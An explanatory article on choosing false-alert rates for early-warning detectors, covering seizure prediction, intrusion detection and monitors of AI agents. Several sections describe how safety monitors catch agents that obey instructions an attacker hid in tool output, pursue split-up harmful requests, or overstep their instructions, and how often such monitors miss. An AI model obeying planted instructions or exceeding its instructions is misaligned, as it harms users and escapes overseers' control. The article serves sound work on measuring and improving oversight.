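# Setting a false-alert rate in advance for early-warning detectors of rare events

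## What is a false alert, and what is it counted against?

An early-warning detector is a rule that scores a process based on what has happened so far and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hospitals use them on patients' recordings to warn of seizures, and plant operators use them on sensor readings to warn of breakdowns. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built many for AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that carry out a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results.

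All of these detectors sometimes raise a false alert, which is an alert when nothing is wrong. The false-alert budget is the highest rate of false alerts that whoever runs the detector declares acceptable before the evaluation (written α when it is a probability). People calculate this rate by dividing the number of false alerts by different totals, so "10% false alerts" can mean that a tenth of the good runs set off an alert, or that a tenth of the alerts were false. These two rates can be very different for the same detector.

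### From observation to alert

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for agents. A step is one action by the agent together with the observation its environment returns, such as a web page or an error message. A trajectory is the whole run, from first step to last. After each step t, the detector computes a score r_t from the task and the steps so far, without access to later steps or the final verdict. The score estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within the next H steps, where the designer chooses H. The detector raises an alert when r_t first reaches a fixed threshold γ.

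The event is what the alert should precede, here the failed end of the run. Lead time is the gap between the first correct alert and the event. In one failed run that Huang and colleagues use as an illustration, the alert comes at step 13 and the failure shows at step 20, so the lead time is seven steps. Choosing H = 7 would not have guaranteed this, because H sets how many steps ahead the score covers, and the alert may still come late or never.

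A score need not be a probability. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) accepts scores of any type from any "verifier", a model that grades the agent's work after each step. A detector has no false-alert rate until someone sets a threshold, because lowering the threshold makes the detector catch more events and raise more false alerts from the same scores.

The event also needs a definition, because the definition determines which alerts are false. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs on retail tasks from an agent benchmark against five rules on tool use. The benchmark had marked 265 of the runs as successes, but 21 of those broke a rule. An alert on one of the 21 is false if the event is "the benchmark marks the run as failed", but correct if the event is "the agent breaks a rule". A clean trajectory is one in which the event, as defined, does not occur.

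Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day. Each run takes 50 steps and 10 minutes, and 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong by the company's written definition. That makes 10 bad runs and 9,990 clean ones a day.

### Alerts against events

Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether there was an alert and whether there was an event. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) provides the counts below, for a hypothetical scanner that checks air cargo for explosives. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain a threat.

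| | Event (threat) | No event (no threat) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | true positive (TP): 90 | false positive (FP), the false alert: 500 |
| **No alert** | false negative (FN), the missed event: 10 | true negative (TN): 9,500 |

Four quantities follow:

- detection rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 0.90
- false-alert rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 500 / 10,000 = 0.05
- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 590 = 0.15
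- false-alarm ratio = FP / (TP + FP) = 500 / 590 = 0.85

Machine-learning papers usually call the detection rate "recall", and statisticians call it "power". The false-alarm ratio is just one minus precision.

Cazares describes how two people see the same scanner. The developer who built it is pleased with its detection rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of 0.05. The operator who has to open the flagged boxes finds nothing in 85% of them. Both are right, and the gap is this wide because so few items contain a threat.

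For early warning, the top left cell needs a time limit, because an alert is useful only if it comes early enough. A detection rate that ignores timing can make a detector look much better than it is. Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with some older methods, two of which caught between 81% and 100% of the failed runs on three of the four benchmarks. But these two methods gave their alerts just before the run ended, when little could still be saved. The detection rate should therefore count only events that the detector alerts on early enough, and someone has to decide how early that is.

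### Rate and ratio

The false-alarm rate divides false alerts by the number of cases without an event, while the false-alarm ratio divides them by the total number of alerts. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives an invented example of a year of daily rain forecasts. Forecasters predicted rain on 120 days, and 38 of those were false alarms, so the ratio is 38/120, or 0.32. It stayed dry on 260 days in total, so the rate is 38/260, or 0.15.

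"False alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio" both shorten to FAR, and even meteorologists, who have long scored yes/no forecasts, mix them up in print. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) wrote that the "false alarm rate" for US tornado warnings in 2003 was 0.76, and explained that only one warning in four came true. That figure is a false alarm ratio, because it is the share of warnings that were false. A false alarm rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters had issued a tornado warning on three quarters of the occasions when there was no tornado.

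The team corrected this two years later in *Corrigendum* (2009), subtitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?". FAR should have stood for the ratio, and the original paper had also swapped the "forecast" and "observed event" headings of its two-by-two table. The team then reviewed the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007 and found 26 articles that used either term, 10 of them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The confusion was therefore not limited to one team, although 26 articles is a small sample.

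They sensibly advised stating how the statistic is calculated. They also suggested considering new names: "probability of false detection" for the rate and "probability of false alarm" for the ratio. But in Cazares's field, "probability of false alarm" already means the rate, false alerts divided by event-free items. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) defines FAR as the ratio but notes that the denominator is sometimes the total number of cases, events and non-events together. In the rain example, that would give 38/365, or 0.10, a third value from the same 38 false alarms.

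Some work on AI agents also calls a false-alarm ratio a false-positive rate. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms that existing safety monitors raised on agents' trajectories, over four pairings of a dataset with a monitor. They found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms fell on safe trajectories, and called this a "high false-positive rate". The figure is a false-alarm ratio because its denominator is the number of alarms. It is useful to a reviewer working through a queue of alarms, but it isn't enough alone to calculate the share of safe trajectories that set off an alarm. A monitor that raises 200 alarms, half of them false, has flagged 10% of the safe trajectories if there were 1,000 of them, and 1% if there were 10,000.

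### What is an event-free case?

For the cargo scanner, each box is one case. Cazares contrasts it with a vehicle that drives ahead of a convoy and looks for bombs under the road. False alerts are easy to count there, since each is a spot where the detector went off and no bomb was buried. It is harder to fill the bottom right cell of the table, which holds the number of times the detector correctly stayed silent. One could divide the road into sections and count those where it did, but the sections could be 10 metres long, or 1 metre, or 1 centimetre. Shorter sections produce more true negatives and a lower false-alert rate, with no change in the detector or the road. Cazares concludes that a true negative does not exist for a system of this kind, and that one should report false alerts per unit of time, area or distance instead.

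An agent's run is somewhere between the box and the road. It has a beginning and an end, so one can treat it as a single case. But the detector computes a score at every step, and each of those scores is an occasion for a false alert. The run also takes up time, and time is what the person on duty has to fill. This leaves three ways of counting:

- The **false-alert rate per trajectory** is the share of clean trajectories with at least one alert.
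- The **false-alert rate per step** is the share of event-free steps at which the detector alerts.
- The **false-alert rate per unit of time** is the number of false alerts divided by the event-free time monitored.

The clean runs in the company's day amount to 9,990 trajectories, 499,500 steps, or 1,665 hours of running time. Any of these can be the denominator of the false-alert rate, and the choice also changes the numerator. If the rate is per trajectory, a clean run with one alert counts the same as a clean run with thirty. A rate per unit of time, such as alerts per hour, is not a proportion and can be larger than 1.

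Recent papers on agents differ on this point, mostly without fuss. Huang and colleagues define their false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs that the detector alerts on, which is a rate per trajectory. Sadhuka and colleagues do the same in symbols. Write M_t for the detector's score after step t, c for the threshold and T for the length of the run, which varies from run to run. They require that

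P(M_t > c for at least one t from 1 to T, given that the run succeeds) ≤ α.

The words "at least one" make the guarantee cover the whole run, however long it lasts. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a failure trigger for physical AI systems, instead aims for a false-trigger rate of 10% *per step*. The paper notes that the steps within a run are correlated and that its threshold changes as the run goes on, so the 10% is not a clean guarantee for a trajectory, and it reports the observed trigger rates. A reader who saw only "α = 0.10" in *AEGIS* and in *E-valuator* could easily mistake them for the same guarantee, but converting between a per-step rate and a whole-run guarantee takes more than a change of units.

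### What a false alert costs

Suppose an alert at the company sends the run to a reviewer. For each false alert, the reviewer has to read up to 50 steps to establish that nothing was wrong. Yan and colleagues note that false alarms from agent monitors in general use human effort and computation, because someone has to investigate each one before dismissing it.

How much harm a given false-alert rate does depends on what happens after an alert. *CURA* (2026) reports an experiment that stopped computer-operating agents at their first alert, with the threshold set at a 10% false-positive rate. This saved 28.3% of the tokens (the units of text that the model generates) and 27% of the steps, but it lowered the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. That 8-point drop is about what one would expect, since a 10% false-positive rate stops roughly one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded.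 Handing the flagged runs over to someone else, instead of stopping them, avoided the loss.

False alerts can also reduce trust, though the evidence for this is more mixed. Cazares (2017), in the journal version of the same article, collects cases of people who silenced their alarms. The clearest is from Los Angeles airport in 2006, where controllers turned off the sound on a radar warning system after a false alarm, and two days later two planes narrowly missed each other. In a 1987 train collision near Baltimore that killed 15 people, somebody had taped over the warning whistle, though the complaint there was that the noise was annoying, not that the warnings were false. Barnes and colleagues question the conventional wisdom that false alarms make the public less willing to respond to the next warning. False alerts certainly take up the reviewer's time, but it is harder to say how quickly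 the reviewer stops believing them. That probably depends on whether the reviewer hears every alert.

### Training, calibration and test data

Measuring any of these rates requires past runs with known outcomes, which are usually divided into separate sets so that each run is used for only one purpose. The detector learns to compute its score from the training data. The scoring rule is then frozen and applied to the calibration data, which the detector has not learned from, to choose a threshold that keeps false alerts within the budget. The test data are used only to measure how the finished detector performs. Huang and colleagues split their runs 70/10/10/10, where the extra tenth is a validation set for choosing among versions of the model during training. Sadhuka and colleagues use "calibration data" more broadly, for everything they use after the verifier exists. They divide these data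 into two sets with no runs in common, one for building a better score from the verifier's grades and one for choosing the threshold. Only the second set is calibration data in the narrow sense. For a rate per trajectory, choosing the threshold requires only clean runs, and the company gets 9,990 of those a day and only 10 of the other kind.

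## Why fix the false-alert rate before the evaluation?

Setting a threshold means trading missed events against false alerts. A standard statistical method for doing this goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's papers on hypothesis tests from 1928 and 1933. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that they treated the two possible errors unequally. A test must first keep the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis (type I error) at or below a level α that the user picks beforehand, usually 0.05. Among the tests that meet this limit, the best one has the lowest probability of keeping a false null hypothesis (type II error).

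For a detector, the null hypothesis is that the run is clean. A type I error is then a false alert and a type II error is a missed event, and the rule becomes:

choose the threshold c that maximises the detection rate, subject to (false-alert rate at c) ≤ α.

With one detector, applying a preset false-alert rate means lowering the threshold until the detector reaches that rate. Several detectors can be compared by setting each one's threshold this way and seeing which catches the most events.

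### Why bound one error first?

*Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) compares this approach with two others. The most common one minimises the total number of errors, which works badly when events are rare because it can favour a detector that never alerts. At the company, such a detector would make only 10 errors a day, one for each bad run. A detector that catches 8 of the 10 bad runs, with false alerts on 1% of the clean ones, would make about 102.

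The other approach puts a cost on each error and minimises the expected cost. The best rule is then to alert whenever the probability of an event exceeds

cost of a false alert / (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss).

If the company knows how much worse it is to miss a bad run than to waste a review, it can calculate when to alert. For example, if missing a bad run is 99 times as bad, it should alert when the probability of a bad run reaches 1%. But Feng and colleagues point out that experts often can't provide this ratio, and that it is sometimes immoral to try, for example with a severe disease. The Neyman-Pearson approach only requires a limit on the rate of one of the errors.

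The limit set in advance could be on missed events instead of false alerts. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the example of cancer diagnosis, where the limit would be on missed cancers because they are the worse error. For the company, limiting false alerts is more practical because it has far more clean runs than bad ones to check a limit against.

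The drawback of fixing the false-alert rate is that it doesn't limit how many bad runs the detector misses. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns that this type II error can be large. In the worst case, the bad runs look almost exactly like clean ones, and a detector with a 1% false-alert rate catches only about 1% of them. Evaluators therefore still have to measure what share of bad runs the detector catches.

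### Choosing after seeing the results

If a researcher tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the one that looks best, some of its success will be luck. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect for a depression questionnaire. In simulated studies of 100 people, the "best" cutoff ranged from 2 points to 21, and picking it from the same data overstated the detection rate by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people, the overstatement fell to 1.8 percentage points. A cutoff of 8, fixed beforehand, gave estimates that matched those for the whole population.

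Choosing a threshold on the same data used to measure the false-alert rate can also make that rate look lower than it is. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, with about half of the cases clean. In each dataset, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the measured false-alert rate at or below 5%. The true rate was below 5% for only about half of these thresholds. The usual remedy is to set the threshold on separate calibration data, with some margin.

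Separate data doesn't help if the researcher picks the budget after seeing the results. Suppose the company is choosing between two detectors, A and B, with these invented results:

| Budget | Clean runs flagged per day | Bad runs A catches (of 10) | Bad runs B catches (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 6 | 3 |
| 10% | 999 | 7 | 9 |

Detector A catches twice as many bad runs as detector B at a 1% false-alert rate, but B catches more at 10%. If detection rates change linearly between those two points, the detectors catch equally many at 6.4%. Each developer can therefore report results at a rate that favors their own detector, such as 1% or 5% for A and 10% for B, without writing anything false. They lose this choice if the company sets the false-alert rate first.

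### The area under the curve

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold. They plot the detection rate against the false-alert rate at every possible threshold and report the area under the resulting curve. The curve is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area is called the AUC or AUROC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

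If straight lines join the points in the example above, A has an AUC of 0.83 and B has 0.91. But B's whole lead comes from thresholds that flag more than 10% of the clean runs. Below that rate, A has slightly more area under its curve. If the company can review only 100 false alerts a day, it would choose the wrong detector by comparing AUCs.

A detector can have a high AUC and still catch nothing at a low false-alert rate. If 8% of clean runs look more suspicious than every bad run, and the other 92% look less suspicious than every bad run, the AUC is 0.92, but the detection rate at a 5% false-alert rate is zero.

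Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, objects that this area also includes performance at thresholds an operator would never select. Precision also depends on the base rate, so an area measured on a test set in which half the runs are bad is a poor guide to performance at a company where 1 in 1,000 is bad.

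### From probe scores to alarms

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined this problem in October 2026 for monitors of language models and agents. Some of the monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Others used only what an outside observer could see, such as the text so far, and "joint" monitors combined the two. Gao tested them on four tasks, using separate calibration data to set thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10%, and then measured the detection rate on test data. These are the results for the joint monitors:

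| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Detection rate, 5% budget | Detection rate, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| The model will refuse the request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| The agent will obey an instruction planted by an attacker | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| The browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Before analysing the detection rates, Gao set a minimum of 80% at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. The calibration data for the last row held only 23 independent clean cases, too few to support a threshold for either budget. The 58% in the third row is also inflated, because the threshold meant to produce 10% false alerts produced 20% on the test data.

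Another monitor on the planted-instruction task averaged the model's activations over the whole request. It had an AUC of 0.922, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Its threshold was so high that it raised no false alerts either. This comparison is limited evidence, because Gao had planned it as a secondary analysis and had required at least 40 such cases for a formal result. The AUC also compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases of ten attempts each. Still, the main monitors on this task caught at most 2 of the 38 cases at the same budget.

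One of Gao's comparisons resembles the invented example. For high-stakes inputs, the activation monitor scored 50% to the text monitor's 38% at the 5% budget, but 65% to the text monitor's 67% at the 10% budget. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero, so the reversal could be chance. Even so, a researcher who wanted either monitor to win could have chosen the budget at which it scored higher.

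Gao also retrained the refusal monitor to do well only at false-alert rates of up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alerts. This result is tentative because Gao had already seen the test data and a similar attempt for the 5% budget made detection much worse.

Gao concludes that a high AUC supports a claim about ranking but is not enough to show that an alarm is usable. Anyone claiming that an alarm is usable must state the threshold, how they set it on independent data, and the operational unit for counting false alerts against the budget (such as one request, or a whole task with all its retries). They must also state what the monitor predicts and when, what information it is compared with, and what burden alerts impose. None of the four tasks met the full standard. Gao still finds some value in probes.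 For high-stakes inputs, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% budget.

### When an AUC is useful

A researcher who develops a general-purpose score often doesn't know who will use it or how many false alerts those users will tolerate. One hospital might accept ten times as many as another. The AUC at least shows whether the score tends to rank events above non-events, and it doesn't change with the base rate. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that detector catches more events at every false-alert rate, and its AUC is higher too.

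The AUC can also be more informative when the false-alert budget is very tight. Blakely tested 216 combinations of detector, disturbance and severity on a real plant, and the detection rate was zero every time in 63 of them. A zero doesn't show whether a detector narrowly missed a disturbance or couldn't detect it at all. A detector that looks for sudden changes had an AUC of 0.500 for a sensor manipulation that shifts readings by a constant amount. It couldn't distinguish the manipulation from normal operation, so no threshold would have helped.

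The whole curve is better than either summary, because readers can look up their own budget on it. Tong and colleagues propose drawing it with confidence bands and using it to choose α. This is reasonable as long as α is chosen on development data, before the final test. Choosing α from the test curve would bring back the problem with detectors A and B.

### Ten auditors at ten different rates

Comparing detectors at a single threshold each is no solution if their false-alert rates differ. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model, AgentForesight-7B, to audit teams of agents while they work. After each step, the auditor either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names the step with the decisive error. They compared it with nine other language models given the same job. The false-alarm rate is per trajectory, and the step accuracy is the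 share of failed runs in which the auditor named exactly the right step. Six of the ten were:

| Auditor | False-alarm rate | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 2.37% | 59.51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.20% | 53.99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.15% | 36.20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.80% | 38.04% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.80% | 38.04% |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.63% | 10.43% |

AgentForesight-7B did best on both measures, with alarms on only 4 of 169 safe runs, so it was clearly the best choice among the auditors as tested. The table doesn't show whether Qwen3-8B is better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was slightly less accurate but raised fewer false alarms. To find out, we would need to run both at the same false-alert rate, but these auditors return a verdict instead of a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

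It is also unclear how far behind the others would be at a 2.37% false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold can normally only lower the detection rate, so a detector that trails at a 43% false-alarm rate would also trail at 2%. But a stricter threshold could raise step accuracy, because the first alarm ends the audit. If an auditor alarms too early, it identifies the wrong step, and a stricter threshold might delay the alarm until the right one.

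Zhang and colleagues calculate the paper's headline score, Exact-F1, only from failed runs, so it leaves out false alarms on safe runs. GPT-4.1 scores higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (27.4 versus 21.1), although it raised alarms on nearly twice as many safe runs. They address false alarms separately by marking a "deployable region" with a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and a step accuracy of at least 50%. Only their own auditor falls inside it. If the false-alarm limit had been 45%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have been inside too. Neither limit would suit the company, where even a 20% rate means about 2,000 false alerts a day.

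### A budget declared in advance

Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The detectors had to spot disturbances that imitate cyberattacks, such as drifting sensors or replayed old readings. Before seeing any results, Blakely set a false-alarm limit of 0.1% of normal samples, about three false alarms a day, and decided to report results at that limit. The second decision matters as much as the first, since a researcher could otherwise set a limit and then emphasize the AUC if it looked better. Blakely set no minimum for "adequate" detection because any minimum would have been chosen after seeing the results.

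At this budget, the best classical statistical method flagged 100% of the disturbed samples in six of seven disturbances of moderate severity on the simulator, and the best neural network flagged at least 89% in two. On the real plant, the best classical method still flagged 100% in seven of nine disturbances, but it flagged only 6% for an artificial flow oscillation, compared with 100% on the simulator. No neural network flagged more than 12% for any disturbance on the real plant. The methods missed almost all replayed readings on both systems. These figures are percentages of samples, so a method with a low figure may still have flagged part of the attack.

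Blakely also asked whether the detectors that did well on the simulator were the ones that did well on the plant. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation) was 0.56 with AUC, 0.54 at the 0.1% budget and 0.32 at a 5% budget. With only 10 or 11 detectors to rank, the differences between these values mean little. AUC would therefore have been enough to answer this question, but a control room could not have used it to find out how much each detector catches at three false alarms a day.

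Fixing the false-alert rate in advance did not guarantee that the detectors would meet it. Blakely set the thresholds using data the detectors had trained on, and detectors usually give such data lower anomaly scores than new data. The real rate could therefore be higher than 0.1%, and the error is probably largest for the neural networks, which fit their training data most closely.

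## How high a false-alert rate is acceptable?

The false-alert limits in the last section ranged from Blakely's 0.1% of normal samples to Zhang and colleagues' 20% of safe runs. People choose a limit mainly by considering how many alerts they can review, what share of alerts should be real, how often the event happens, and what each alert costs or saves. These considerations can give limits that differ by a factor of 50 for the same detector.

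### Review capacity

If the people on duty can check R alerts a day, and N clean cases pass the detector in that time, the budget is

α = R / N.

Suppose the company's reviewers can read 100 flagged runs a day. With 9,990 clean runs, α is 1.0%. True alerts take up reviews too, so if the detector catches 8 of the 10 bad runs, 92 reviews remain for false alerts and the budget drops to 0.92%. This is still an average, and on about half of all days the queue would be longer than 100. To exceed 100 on only about 1 day in 40, the company would have to aim for 82 alerts a day, which means a false-alert rate of about 0.7%. (This assumes that runs set off alerts independently of each other. If they come in clusters, the company needs more slack.)

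In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) defend this way of choosing α for monitors of AI agents. They built about 6,200 transcripts, many of which show an agent being misused. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output. They compared 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag up to 10% of benign transcripts.

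They think review capacity, rather than a target for precision, determines α in practice. One reason is that precision depends on how common misuse is, whereas an operator can set the threshold for a given false-alert rate using only benign transcripts. They also cite earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which reviewers could audit only 2% of trajectories. That limit covers true alerts as well as false ones, but true alerts add very little to the total when misuse is rare.

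At the 10% budget, a monitor that read the whole transcript so far and judged the agent's current action caught 94% of the split-up attacks and 99.7% of the hidden instructions. (Some other monitors couldn't meet the budget at any threshold, because too many benign transcripts tied at the top score.) But a 10% rate would give the company 999 false alerts a day, ten times what its reviewers can read, so the company would need to know what the monitor catches at 1%.

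The number of false alerts also depends on which harmless cases the monitor sees. Pramod and colleagues tested transcripts in which the agent refused a harmful request before doing any harm. With most of the underlying models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. If users often make requests that the agent refuses, a budget based on ordinary benign runs will leave the company with too few reviewers.

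### Base rate and precision

A budget that fits the reviewers' capacity can still fill their queue almost entirely with false alerts. To see how many will be real, let p be the base rate (the share of all runs that go wrong), d the detection rate and f the false-alert rate. Of all runs, a share p × d are bad and flagged, and a share (1 − p) × f are clean and flagged. Bayes' rule then gives

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

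At the company, p is 0.001. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alert rate of 1%, precision is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or about 7%. Each day, that means 8 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Catching all 10 bad runs would raise precision to only 9%. Cutting the false-alert rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 44%, if the detector still caught 8 of them.

We can also turn the formula round to find the false-alert rate that a given precision requires:

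f = [p / (1 − p)] × d × (1 − precision) / precision.

For a precision of 50%, the last factor is 1 and f is 0.08%, which gives 8 false alerts a day, one for each true alert. For a precision of 90%, f is 0.009%, or less than one false alert a day. Both results assume that the detector still catches 80% of bad runs at the stricter threshold, and it will usually catch fewer. If it caught only 40%, a precision of 50% would require an f of 0.04%. Some detectors have no useful threshold that satisfies the formula.

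In 2000, Axelsson made this calculation for software that searches computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. For example, if 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and the test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

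Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produce 1,000,000 log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software detects every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it detects 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58% at the same false-alarm rate. At 100 false alarms a day, at most 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

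These inputs are assumptions, and a busier or quieter site would have different ones. The conclusion depends less on them, because the false-alarm rate has to be about as small as the base rate before half the alarms are real. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is less strict than it sounds. Axelsson counts 10 records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, so the rate amounts to one false alarm a day, compared with two real intrusions.

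### How often the event happens

Researchers who try to predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings often use a limit of 0.15 false predictions per hour. The convention goes back to *The seizure prediction characteristic* (Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues, 2003), which proposed the average frequency of seizures as a guide to the highest tolerable rate. An earlier study had reported an average of up to 3.6 seizures a day, or 0.15 per hour, during hospital monitoring before surgery. Seizures are more common in that setting because doctors reduce patients' medication.

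The reasoning is the precision calculation with time as the denominator. If seizures occur λ times an hour, the method predicts a share d of them, and it makes F false predictions an hour, then

precision = d × λ / (d × λ + F).

When F equals λ, precision is at most 50%, and lower if the method misses some seizures. Winterhalder and colleagues therefore treated 0.15 as a rate above which a method is of questionable use. They did not claim that every method with a lower rate is good enough.

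They also thought a limit of 0.15 false predictions per hour was unsuitable for patients at home. People whose epilepsy resists medication have about three seizures a month under normal conditions, or 0.0042 per hour, so at least 97% of their alarms would be false at that rate. A limit equal to their own seizure frequency would be about 36 times stricter. It would also be much harder to test, because checking a limit of three false predictions a month takes at least ten days of seizure-free recording per patient, and Winterhalder and colleagues had 24 hours.

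Later researchers adopted the number but did not always keep this caveat. Gadhoumi, Gotman and Lina (2015), in *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction*, call 0.15 per hour the "critical" rate and report their results at it. At that rate, one version of their method predicted 80.5% of seizures in the 13 of 17 patients for whom it beat chance, and kept those patients under warning a quarter of the time. But they give the ordinary frequency as three seizures per *day*, which would make the hospital rate almost normal. If the ordinary frequency is three per month, the hospital rate is far too high for everyday use.

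Applied to the company, the same rule allows 10 false alerts a day, one for each bad run, or 0.1% of the clean runs.

Winterhalder and colleagues add that the limit should depend on the patient and on what an alarm triggers, not just on how often seizures occur. A false warning frightens the patient for as long as the seizure might still come. A device that responds with drugs or electrical stimulation can cause side effects, which add up if many alarms are false.

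### The break-even rate

To include them, let b be what a true alert saves on average, after paying for the review, and c what a false alert costs. Per run, the alerts save p × d × b and cost (1 − p) × f × c. These are equal at the break-even rate

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × (b / c).

Suppose a review costs the company $10 and a true alert saves $500. Then f* is 4.0%. At a false-alert rate of 1%, the company saves $4,000 a day on the 8 bad runs it catches and spends about $1,000 reviewing false alerts. So a precision of 7% can be acceptable if reviews are cheap. But if each alert stops the run, and a false one wastes $100 of work, f* falls to 0.4%. With the same detector, a false-alert rate of 1% would then lose the company about $6,000 a day.

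The break-even rate is a poor target, because a company that reaches it gains nothing from its detector. Suppose lowering the threshold would raise the false-alert rate from 1% to 2% and the detection rate from 80% to 85%. The 100 extra false alerts would cost $1,000 a day, and catching an extra bad run every other day would save $250 a day. The company should keep the higher threshold, even though 2% is well below break-even. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the additional true alerts save more than the additional false ones cost.

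Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated break-even rates for monitors of simulated robots, which handled objects under the control of an AI model. After an alarm, the robot stops, resets and starts again. Stopping a doomed attempt saves the time it would have wasted before the limit of 220 steps. Stopping a good attempt costs a reset and a fresh attempt. With one reset as the unit of cost, their formula is

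f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × s(T_f − t_d) / [1 − s(T_g − t_g) + C].

Here s is the cost of one step. A failed attempt lasts T_f steps, and the alarm comes at step t_d, so a true alarm saves s(T_f − t_d). The bracket on the right is the cost of a false alarm. It equals the cost of the reset, minus the cost of the steps the robot skipped by stopping at step t_g instead of finishing at step T_g, plus the average cost C of completing the task from a new start.

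They applied this to a simple monitor that measures how long the robot's hand has barely moved, on two robot-control models:

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures with an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average step of the alarm in a failed attempt | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

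For OpenVLA-OFT, the average true alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets, 14 times what a true alarm saves. Using the monitor raised the effort per completed task by about 28% compared with never intervening.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned the threshold for 5% false alarms, but the actual rate was higher. A rate of 5% would still have been too high, because the highest acceptable rate is only 2.0% to 3.3% even for an ideal detector, which recognises every failure at the first step. They also tried choosing thresholds by cost for eight combinations of a monitor and a response. In five of them, the threshold with the lowest cost on the validation data led to no alarms on the test data, and none of the eight produced a clear saving.

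When the alarm triggered a short scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra loss fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. More frequent failures also favored intervening. With a weakened robot that failed 34% of the time, another monitor did slightly better than never intervening.

These break-even rates depend on prices that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose rather than measured. For OpenVLA-OFT, the simple monitor cost more than it saved even when they varied the price of the robot's time tenfold. A bigger limitation is that every failure in the simulation was a timeout, which wasted time but broke nothing. If a real robot damaged equipment when it failed, b would be larger and the owner could accept many more false alarms.

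### When a false alert costs one retry

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate from real use. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier checks its riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff, the system blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. A fast filter alone blocked 8.5%, but a slower second check let most of those through. The second check also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, against 6.6% for the filter alone.

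The 0.4% rate is a share of benign tool calls, and one run can contain many of them. If the company's agents made one such call per step, this rate would mean about 2,000 false blocks a day, far too many for its reviewers. Anthropic can accept this rate because most blocks never reach a person. The agent is told why its action was blocked and tries another way, so a false positive usually leads to a single retry. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

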